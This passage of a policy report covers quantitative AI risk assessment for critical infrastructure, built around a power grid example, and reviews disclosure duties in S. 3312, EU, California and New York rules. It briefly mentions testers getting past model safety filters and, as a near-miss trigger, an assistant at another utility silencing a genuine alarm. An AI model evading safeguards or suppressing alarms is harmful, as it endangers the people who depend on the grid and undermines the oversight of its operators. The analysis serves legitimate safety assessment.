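4. **Estimate how severe the harm would be and how likely it is** within a fixed period, such as a year.
5. **Look up the risk level**, from 0 to 9, in a table that combines severity and likelihood.

In the second step, the assessor considers harm from competence, where the system succeeds at something people don't want, and harm from incompetence, where it fails at something they do want. These correspond closely to maximum capability and reliable performance. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms, but they also warn that the two can combine. For example, an agent might plan well but fail to notice the side effects of its plan.

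For the likelihood, the assessor splits the chain into steps. In its simplest form,

P(harm) = P(ability exists) × P(misuse, given the ability) × P(damage, given misuse)

where P means probability. If a model has a 90% chance of being able to write grid attack code, there is a 20% chance that somebody uses it for this within the year, and such an attack has a 5% chance of cutting the power, the result is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.9%. Each factor after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the assessor cannot simply multiply three figures from unrelated studies.

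Test results can serve as evidence for single steps. In an example from Wisakanto and colleagues, testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts. The assessor considers how closely the test matched the real situation, then uses the 30% as part of the evidence for that step. The assessor also records the assumptions and how much the result would change if they were wrong. When several people assess a system, they first make separate estimates, then compare their reasoning and keep the highest remaining estimate.

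The severity scale has six levels. A harm can qualify through deaths, financial damage or several other measures, including lost jobs and environmental damage.

| Level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2, tragic | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash |
| 3, severe | 700 | $7 billion | Hurricane Katrina |
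| 4, devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | The Iraq War |
| 5, extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
| 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

The $40 billion at level 4 looks like a misprint for $400 billion, since levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 all use $10 million per death. Most of the likelihood levels cover a factor of ten, and the highest runs from 1 in 10 to certainty. Some of the examples for assessors choosing a level are also wrong. Rolling a double six three times in a row appears in the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, but its chance is 1 in 46,656. An assessor who relied on that example could overestimate a risk by a factor of more than 40.

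### Expected harm and marginal risk

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a model adds to a danger that already exists. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year to shut down part of a power grid, and each success costs $200 million. The average yearly loss, or expected harm, is

expected harm = attempts × probability of success × loss

Marginal risk is the expected harm with the model available minus the expected harm without it.

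| Situation | Success rate | Successes a year | Expected harm a year | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.5% | 0.5 | $100 million | None |
| Model with safeguards | 2% | 2 | $400 million | $300 million |
| Model without safeguards | 5% | 5 | $1 billion | $900 million |

The safeguards therefore prevent $600 million of harm a year, two-thirds of what the model would otherwise add. If the developer released the weights and attackers removed the safeguards, the last row would apply.

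The 2% can be split further. Suppose attackers who get past the safeguards succeed 5% of the time and the rest do no better than they would without the model. If a share *q* of attackers get past, then

5*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) = 2

and *q* is one-third. The developer can turn this into a target for its tests. If it wanted a marginal risk of no more than $200 million, the overall success rate could not exceed 1.5%, so the safeguards would have to stop all but 22% of attackers.

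Each of the three descriptions supplies part of the calculation. The last column shows what happens when only one input changes.

| Input | Where it comes from | Effect of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts: 100 a year | Context (who can reach the model and might attack); structure (how much hardware a private copy needs) | 200 attempts with the model: $800 million a year, of which $700 million is marginal |
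| Success without safeguards: 5% | Capability (maximum capability, with the best tools) | 10%: about $730 million |
| Success without the model: 0.5% | Capability (the comparison with people working alone) | 1%: about $470 million, but marginal risk falls to about $270 million |
| Attackers who get past the safeguards: one-third | Structure (which filters exist); context (the access route) | One-half: $550 million |
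| Loss: $200 million | Context (who depends on the grid and how fast it recovers) | If 1 success in 100 costs $10 billion: about $600 million |

The first row is easy to overlook. A model that makes attacks easier may also attract people who would not otherwise have tried, so the number of attempts may differ with and without the model.

Test uncertainty can outweigh all these changes. Suppose the 2% came from a trial in which 2 of 100 simulated attacks succeeded. The exact 95% interval runs from about 0.24% to 7%, so the expected harm could be from about $50 million to $1.4 billion. The lower figure is less than the expected harm without any model, so the trial would not establish that the model adds risk. The assessor could still cite the upper figure to justify precautions.

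Marginal risk also depends on what is already available. If ten developers released models one after another, and each model raised the success rate by 0.15 percentage points, each developer could truthfully report a marginal risk of $30 million a year, measured against the models already on the market. Together, the ten releases would raise the yearly harm from $100 million to $400 million. An assessment should therefore give the total as well as the marginal figure, and measure both against a fixed starting date.

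### Harm by error

For harm by error, the number of decisions and the system's reliable performance drive the estimate. The power company's assistant drafts switching orders, and engineers approve them. With invented numbers again:

expected harm = decisions × error rate × share of errors that engineers miss × loss

Suppose the assistant drafts 50,000 orders a year in ordinary conditions and gets 0.2% of them wrong, or 100 orders. If engineers miss 5% of these and each missed error costs $2 million, the expected harm is $10 million a year. Without the assistant, the engineers' own mistakes cost $16 million a year, including mistakes made during storms. The assistant seems to save $6 million a year.

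On storm nights, the assistant drafts another 1,000 orders and gets 20 of them (2%) wrong. The hurried engineers miss ten of these errors, which cost another $20 million. This brings the yearly total to $30 million, so the assistant increases the harm by $14 million. Storm orders make up only about 2% of the total but cause two-thirds of the damage, so an assessor who had tested the assistant only in ordinary conditions would have recommended it.

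The capability description has to give the error rate in each kind of weather, and supporting a figure of 0.2% takes about 1,500 consecutive test orders without a mistake. The context description gives the number of orders, the engineers' workload and the cost of a power cut. The structure description shows whether a filter catches some errors before an engineer sees them.

If 20 similar companies used the same assistant, each would see only its own $14 million a year in added harm, but the total would be $280 million, nearly as much as the $300 million from misuse of the safeguarded model.

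### False precision

Critics of such calculations object that a figure like $400 million looks like a measurement when most of its inputs are guesses. Small changes in the guesses can also have large effects. If a chain has five steps and each has a probability of 80%, the overall probability is 33%. At 90% a step it is 59%, and few experts could say whether 80% or 90% was right. If the number of attempts, the success rate and the loss could each be wrong by a factor of three, their product could be wrong by a factor of 27, though about 7 is typical if the errors are independent.

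Wisakanto and colleagues accept much of this. They acknowledge that the estimates are subjective, that nobody can check most forecasts of unprecedented events, and that assessors may rely too heavily on the examples they are given. They still favour making the estimates, because they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. To allow for the weaknesses, they estimate in wide bands, usually a factor of ten, and publish the reasoning with the number.

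Wide bands can hide the difference an assessor most needs to see, even though they make an estimate look less exact. In the grid example, the chance of at least one successful attack in a year is 39% without the model, 87% with the safeguarded model and 99% with the unprotected one. All three cases fall into the highest likelihood band and have damage at severity level 2, so the method gives them the same risk level, 5, although the expected harm differs by up to a factor of ten. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest using the scores to judge how well safeguards work, but here the scores would show no benefit from them.

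The risk levels also involve a value judgement. A globally catastrophic event with a chance between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million gets level 6, one higher than the attacks on the grid. If the event would cause $400 trillion in losses, its expected cost is only $4 million to $40 million. There are good reasons to give extra weight to a disaster from which the world might not recover, but users of the score should know that it includes this weighting. Keeping the highest estimate also means that a larger team will tend to produce a higher score for the same system.

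Describing a risk in words is no safer than calculating it, because an assessor who calls a risk "moderate" has also made assumptions about attempts, success rates and losses that readers cannot see. The calculation is most useful for finding the input that would change the decision, such as the share of attackers who get past the safeguards. An assessor should give the result as a range and show the inputs beside it.

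### What counts as a "significant risk"

Under S. 3312, a listed use made a system critical-impact only if it also posed a "significant risk". The 2023 text defined this as a danger to people that was severe, intense, probable and long-lasting all at once.

Requiring a high probability excludes rare catastrophes. Suppose a system that manages a grid has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a blackout that costs $100 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, the same as from the attacks without any model. Yet the system could fall outside the definition, because the probability is low and the blackout might last only a few days. The definition also doesn't give a period over which to measure the probability. One attack with the safeguarded model has a 2% chance of success, but the chance of at least one success in a year is 87%, and a deployer could choose whichever figure suited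 it.

The substitute that the U.S. Senate's Commerce Committee reported in 2024 makes the qualities alternatives. A significant risk became the risk of either of these:

- "high-impact, severe, high-intensity, or long-duration harm to individuals";
- "a high probability of substantial harm to individuals".

The first would cover the rare blackout. The second would cover a system whose frequent mistakes each do substantial harm, but not one whose frequent mistakes are trivial. This is more careful than the Future of Life Institute's proposal to let any one of the four original qualities suffice.

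The new definition may overcorrect by covering too much. Its first part sets no minimum probability, so on a literal reading a one-in-a-billion chance of a deadly blackout would count. The term "long-duration" could also cover a minor harm that lasts for years. A system would still need to have one of the listed uses, which limits the effect, but regulators or courts would probably have had to decide how small a chance they could ignore.

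The committee also changed the test for rights. The 2023 text covered a significant risk to constitutional rights. Under the substitute, the use must pose a significant risk to safety or actually "violate" those rights. The vendor of a police face-recognition system could then argue that a risk of violating rights is not enough, although that risk is usually all an assessor can estimate before release.

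For the control-room assistant, the 2024 definition makes the result fairly clear. A wrong order that cuts the power to a hospital could kill patients, which is severe harm to individuals. The power company would not have to show that such an order was likely, whereas under the 2023 text it could have argued that the risk was not significant because the engineers caught 95% of errors.

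## Who supplies the information and how it is kept current

No single company can fill in the descriptions of structure, context and capability. The developer of a language model knows its parameter count and its results on tests for dangerous abilities, while the power company knows how many engineers are on shift and which hospitals depend on which line. An assessment therefore depends on companies sharing these facts and updating one another when they change.

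### What each party knows

The table shows who usually has each kind of information first. It covers the case where a software vendor built the control-room assistant on a developer's model and sold it to the power company.

| Information | Who has it first | Who else needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Size, architecture, training data and compute | Developer | Regulator; vendor in part |
| Maximum capability; tests of the model's safeguards | Developer and outside testers | Regulator, vendor and power company |
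| Harness, tools and filters | Vendor | Power company |
| Error rate with the company's own manuals and alarms | Nobody, until the company tests it | Vendor and developer |
| Users, permissions and oversight | Power company | Vendor; regulator |
| Incidents | Whoever notices them | Everyone who uses the same model |

Developers may know little about how customers use their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined what 13 developers publish. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to other businesses, disclosed that they lack information from deployers about how much people use their models and for what purposes.

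Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) notes that organisations that cannot see a model's training or architecture often assess it by its observed performance and documented behaviour. They then have to rely more on testing during installation and monitoring afterwards. This can work well when a buyer is assessing harm by error, since the power company can count wrong switching orders without knowing how many parameters the model has. It works badly for misuse, because few utilities employ people who can get a language model to produce attack code, and a vendor is unlikely to let them try with the safeguards off. The company therefore has to rely on the developer or an outside tester to assess the model's maximum capability.

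### What the bill would have made developers hand over

Section 206(c) of S. 3312 dealt with this split by requiring developers to inform deployers. The table compares the U.S. Senate's 2023 text with the committee's 2024 substitute.

| Subject | 2023 text | 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | A developer that agrees "through a contract or license" to supply a deployer | A developer that "agrees to provide" technologies or services to a deployer |
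| Training data | Size, sources, copyrighted data and personal information | Size, content and types; also any steps to remove copyrighted material and protect personal information |
| Model | Kinds of input and output, size, architecture | The same |
| Capabilities, limitations and risks | Those "known" at the time of development | Those "known or reasonably foreseeable" at the time of development |
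| Use | Intended purpose; permitted, restricted and prohibited uses and users; potential for other uses | The same, with recommended safeguards |

These items are a minimum. The general duty was to provide whatever the deployer reasonably needed for its own assessment.

The most important change for capabilities is from "known" to "known or reasonably foreseeable". A duty to report only known capabilities favours a developer that doesn't look for them. A developer that never tested whether its model could write attack code for grid software could truthfully report that it knew of no such ability. Under the 2024 wording, it would also have had to report an ability it should have expected, for example because its previous model had it.

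The new wording still did not require the developer to run a test, and neither version required it to report success rates. A developer could have met the duty by writing "the model may assist with some cyberattacks", which is as uninformative as "strong at cyber tasks".

Both versions also limited this item to capabilities, limitations and risks "at the time of the development". If, two months after release, outside testers found a better way to get the model to produce attack code, the developer could argue that the item did not cover their finding. The power company could reply that it needed the finding to update its assessment, so the general duty applied. The bill did not settle which of them would be right.

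The heading of the item on the model calls for documentation of "structure and context", but the item lists only structural facts, probably because a developer knows little about context. The closest a developer can come to documenting context is to state which uses it intended and which it prohibits.

Under the 2023 text, the licence that comes with a downloaded open-weight model might have been enough to create the duty. The substitute dropped the words "contract or license", so a developer that publishes weights for anyone to download could argue that it never agreed to provide anything to the power company in particular.

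The fines in the 2023 text applied to deployers. If the developer refused to disclose the model's size or known weaknesses, the power company could have faced a penalty for the gap in its assessment. The company would have needed a clause in its contract to make the developer cooperate.

### Trade secrets and confidential information

Under section 206(e), nothing in the section required the deployer to disclose trade secrets, other intellectual property or confidential business information, or permitted the Secretary of Commerce to do so. The 2023 text exempted information "relating to" a trade secret, while the substitute exempted only information "constituting" one. It also dropped a separate exemption for privileged information, such as legal advice.

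The exemption names the deployer and the Secretary but not the developer, so on a literal reading a developer could not have used it to refuse the power company's questions. But developers usually share facts such as a model's size, test results and known weaknesses under a confidentiality agreement, and the power company could then have left them out of its report to the Secretary as confidential business information.

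A court might have read "disclose" to mean "publish", in which case the Secretary would still have received everything. The text supports either reading. The deployer's duty to answer the Secretary's requests about a category would also have ended once a relevant technical standard for that category came out, even one from a private standards body that the Secretary accepted.

### What the EU, California and New York require

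The EU and several US states have since passed disclosure rules for developers. Annex XI of the EU AI Act lists the contents of the technical file that a developer keeps for the authorities, and Annex XII lists the information it gives to "downstream providers", the companies that build its model into their own systems. A voluntary code of practice helps developers show that they comply. Its transparency chapter includes a documentation form, and its safety chapter requires a safety report for models with systemic risk.

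California's 2025 law, SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely. Illinois requires an audit in addition to this kind of disclosure.

| Rule | Structure | Context | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex XI | Architecture, parameters, training data, compute, energy | Intended tasks, acceptable uses, distribution | Test methods and results, for systemic-risk models only |
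| Annex XII | Architecture, parameters, formats, training data | Intended tasks, acceptable uses, links with other software | No test results listed |
| EU code: documentation form | The basic facts from both annexes | Intended uses and distribution | No test results |
| EU code: safety report | Outline of the architecture and training | How people use the model, or are likely to | Test results, tendencies, safeguards and the reasons for release |
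| California, SB 53 | Kinds of output and languages, but not size or compute | Intended uses and restrictions | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, from large developers |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar to California | Similar to California |

The requirements for what a deployer must be told are weakest on capability. Downstream providers must be able to gain "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, according to the law firm Steptoe's guide *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024). But a developer could supply every item listed in Annex XII without giving any success rates. The detailed test results that the EU requires go to the regulator.

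Each fact's usefulness also depends on who receives it.

| Recipient | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | The Annex XI file on request; safety reports from developers that signed that chapter of the code; serious incidents involving systemic-risk models | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days; regular summaries of risks from large developers' internal use | Serious incidents within 72 hours |
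| Deployers | Annex XII information, for those that build their own systems | Only what the public gets | Only what the public gets |
| Public | A summary of the training data | Large developers' safety frameworks; a report on each new model | Similar to California |

The EU's public summary is mainly for people with claims over the training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* explains that the summary should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. An engineer would learn little from the summary about how the model handles grid alarms.

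The EU duties took effect on 2 August 2025, with penalties from 2 August 2026, as Wan and colleagues note. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Congress could still pass a federal law that overrides both state laws.

A power company in the EU that built its own assistant would therefore be entitled to the Annex XII information. If it bought a finished assistant, the vendor would receive that information and might not pass it on. From December 2027, vendors of high-risk systems must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. This is the first of these duties that would give the power company something close to an error rate, although the vendor would not have measured it on the company's own alarms.

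Steptoe explains that the duty to inform downstream providers does not apply to models under a free and open-source licence unless they pose systemic risk. The training compute of an open-weight model such as Mistral Large 4 could be above or below the EU threshold, so the power company's right to documentation might depend on an operation count it cannot check.

### How much developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what developers tell the public. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, of which 34 concern the resources used to build the model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use. For the 2025 edition, seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then challenge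 their scores, and these challenges raised the average by almost 10 points.

The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The table groups nine of the index's topics under the bill's three headings.

| Heading | Topic in the index | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Properties of the training data, such as its size and languages | 15% |
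| Structure | Training compute, including energy use | 26% |
| Structure | How the developer acquired its data | 31% |
| Structure | Model information, such as size and architecture | 38% |
| Context | Usage data | 25% |
| Context | Impact, including who uses the model and in which products | 29% |
| Context | Acceptable use policy | 69% |
| Capability | Risks | 32% |
| Capability | Capabilities | 40% |

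Developers publish far more about how customers may use a model than about how customers actually use it. On structure, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for model information. That group includes an indicator covering the kinds of input and output, size, components and architecture, nearly the same items that section 206(c) lists.

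The score for capabilities was 40%, but companies published results far more often than the means of checking them. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers could not tell how much of a score came from memorization. Only four companies tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and only three published evidence that their safeguards worked.

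The average had been 58 in 2024, but Stanford University (2025) warns that the criteria changed. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, only nine stayed the same, and several of the others were stricter, so part of the fall comes from harder questions. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% to 30%.

The index has other limits for an assessor. Every indicator counts equally, so a company gets as much credit for publishing an organisation chart as for publishing a risk evaluation. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) points out that the score measures disclosure, not the quality of the model. The score also leaves out anything a developer tells customers or regulators in private.

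The 2025 edition covers the companies' main models as of May 2025, before the EU and California rules applied. Exame still described it as the current edition in October 2026, so the index cannot yet show whether those rules have made developers more open.

### Reasons for withholding information

Developers may withhold details of a model's safeguards, or of how they protect its weights, for fear of helping an attacker. They may also want to keep rivals from learning how they use their computing budget. Wan and colleagues add two legal reasons for withholding information. Developers facing copyright claims have a reason not to list their training data, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Publishing a model's risks could also help customers who later sue over harm from those risks.

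Security is a strong reason to withhold some facts and a weak reason to withhold others. A prompt that reliably draws out attack code should stay secret, but its success rate is much less useful to an attacker and is what a regulator most needs. Eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, published enough about their protections against theft to earn the index's point for it. Wan and colleagues believe that disclosure at that level does little or no harm to security.

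The competition argument is harder to assess. IBM scored 95, so a company can publish nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But the version of Granite whose cost IBM disclosed has 8 billion parameters and cost about $10 million to build, so IBM had less to lose than a developer that has spent billions. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the model's risks. A large utility could therefore try to obtain by contract the information a developer won't publish.

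Confidential disclosure addresses much of the concern about competition, because a regulator can receive the parameter count and the full test results without showing them to a rival, as under Annex XI. It does less to address the fear of lawsuits, since a court might order the developer to produce the same documents. The public also has to depend on the regulator's skill and willingness to read them.

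Alternatively, an outside auditor could read the failed attempts in a cyber test, judge whether the testers tried hard enough, and publish only the conclusion. This works only if the auditor can publish conclusions the developer dislikes. Because METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, readers had to take METR's word that the review had not changed its conclusions. A better contract would let the developer remove named secrets but not findings, and would let the auditor state that the developer had removed something. Giving auditors access also creates a security risk, as RUSI found when it examined how evaluators' accounts are managed.

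Deployers also have information they need to keep secret. If a public file stated that the power company's engineers approve most storm orders without reading them, an attacker could learn from it when to strike. The company should give that entry to its regulator and vendor but leave it out of any published version.

Under California's law, a developer may remove trade secrets and security details from its published documents, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. An assessor could similarly mark each missing entry as "withheld", "not measured" or "unknown", and name whoever holds the information and anyone independent who has checked it.

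### Why two years is too long

S. 3312 required a new assessment at least every two years. By Epoch AI's count, the leading AI model changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median model led for about seven weeks. A deployer that always switched to the newest leader would have used about 15 models between one required assessment and the next.

The lead has kept changing. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index in the second week of November. That index is a different ranking from Epoch AI's, so this change cannot simply be added to the 17.

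Most power companies will not switch models every seven weeks, and one that keeps a fixed version may see no change in its error rate. The risk of misusing that version can still change. A new model may help attackers more than the old ones did, which alters the baseline for marginal risk, and a new harness may get more capability from the same weights. The bill did not allow for this, because the deployer could state in its update that nobody had made significant changes to the system.

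Section 203 of the bill required the deployer of a high-impact system, such as one that decides on university admissions, to send an updated report after a material change to the system's purpose or to the type of data it used. Section 206 should also have required this for critical-impact systems, but it did not. If the power company had let its assistant start switching lines by itself a month after the assessment, the next fixed deadline would have been almost two years away.

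### Events that should prompt a new assessment

An assessor can tie updates to the events that make an entry wrong. The table lists five such events, with examples from the control room.

| Event | Example | What to reassess | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tool or permission | The assistant can now send switching orders itself | Components, oversight and expected harm | Before switching it on |
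| New access | A contractor gets a remote login | Users, account controls and the chance of misuse | Before opening the account |
| Fine-tuning or a new model version | The vendor trains the model on the company's fault logs | Error rates, refusals and dangerous abilities | Before installation |
| Higher test result | An outside tester doubles the model's success rate at attacks on grid software | Maximum capability, safeguards and marginal risk | Within days of the news |
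| Incident or near miss | An assistant at another utility silences a genuine alarm | The entry that proved wrong, and every conclusion based on it | At once, with the affected function off if necessary |

The company controls the first three events, so it can finish the assessment before making the change. For the other two, the most it can do is react quickly. Near misses belong on the list because they can give early warning. OpenAI's staff noticed agents reaching the internet in late May 2026, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began.

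The safety chapter of the EU's code works in much the same way. A developer must update its safety report when new tools, a change in how people use the model, a serious incident, or something else seriously undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. If the developer plans the change, it must finish the update before release. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

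Too many triggers could overwhelm a small company. If the vendor adjusts the assistant every week, the power company can't repeat the whole assessment each time. It could instead keep a fixed set of past alarms with known answers, test the assistant on them after every update, and start a fuller review only if the results get worse.

Suppose the set has 500 alarms. The old version got 10 wrong and the new one gets 20 wrong, including four that both got wrong. The remaining 22 errors distinguish the versions, because the update introduced 16 errors and removed six. If the two versions were equally good, each of the 22 could as easily have gone either way, and the chance of 16 or more being new errors would be

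P(X ≥ 16), with X ~ Binomial(22, ½) ≈ 2.6%

The company would have good reason to keep the old version while it investigated. It should also read the 16 new errors, since a single error that cuts off a hospital would justify a review regardless of the total. And it should regularly replace some of the alarms, in case the vendor has tuned the assistant to pass them.

None of this works if the company doesn't know that the model has changed. All 13 developers in the transparency index published a change log, but Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI did not disclose how they number and retire versions. The power company's contract should therefore require the vendor to give notice before any change to the model, the harness or the filters, and to promptly report higher test results and incidents elsewhere. In return, the company would report its own incidents to the vendor, which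 could warn other customers.

Reviews at a fixed interval are still useful for catching changes that nobody announces. Experienced engineers retire, manuals go out of date and the assistant's memory gradually fills with old entries. A yearly review would catch many of these changes, and the company could hold it in the weeks before the storm season.
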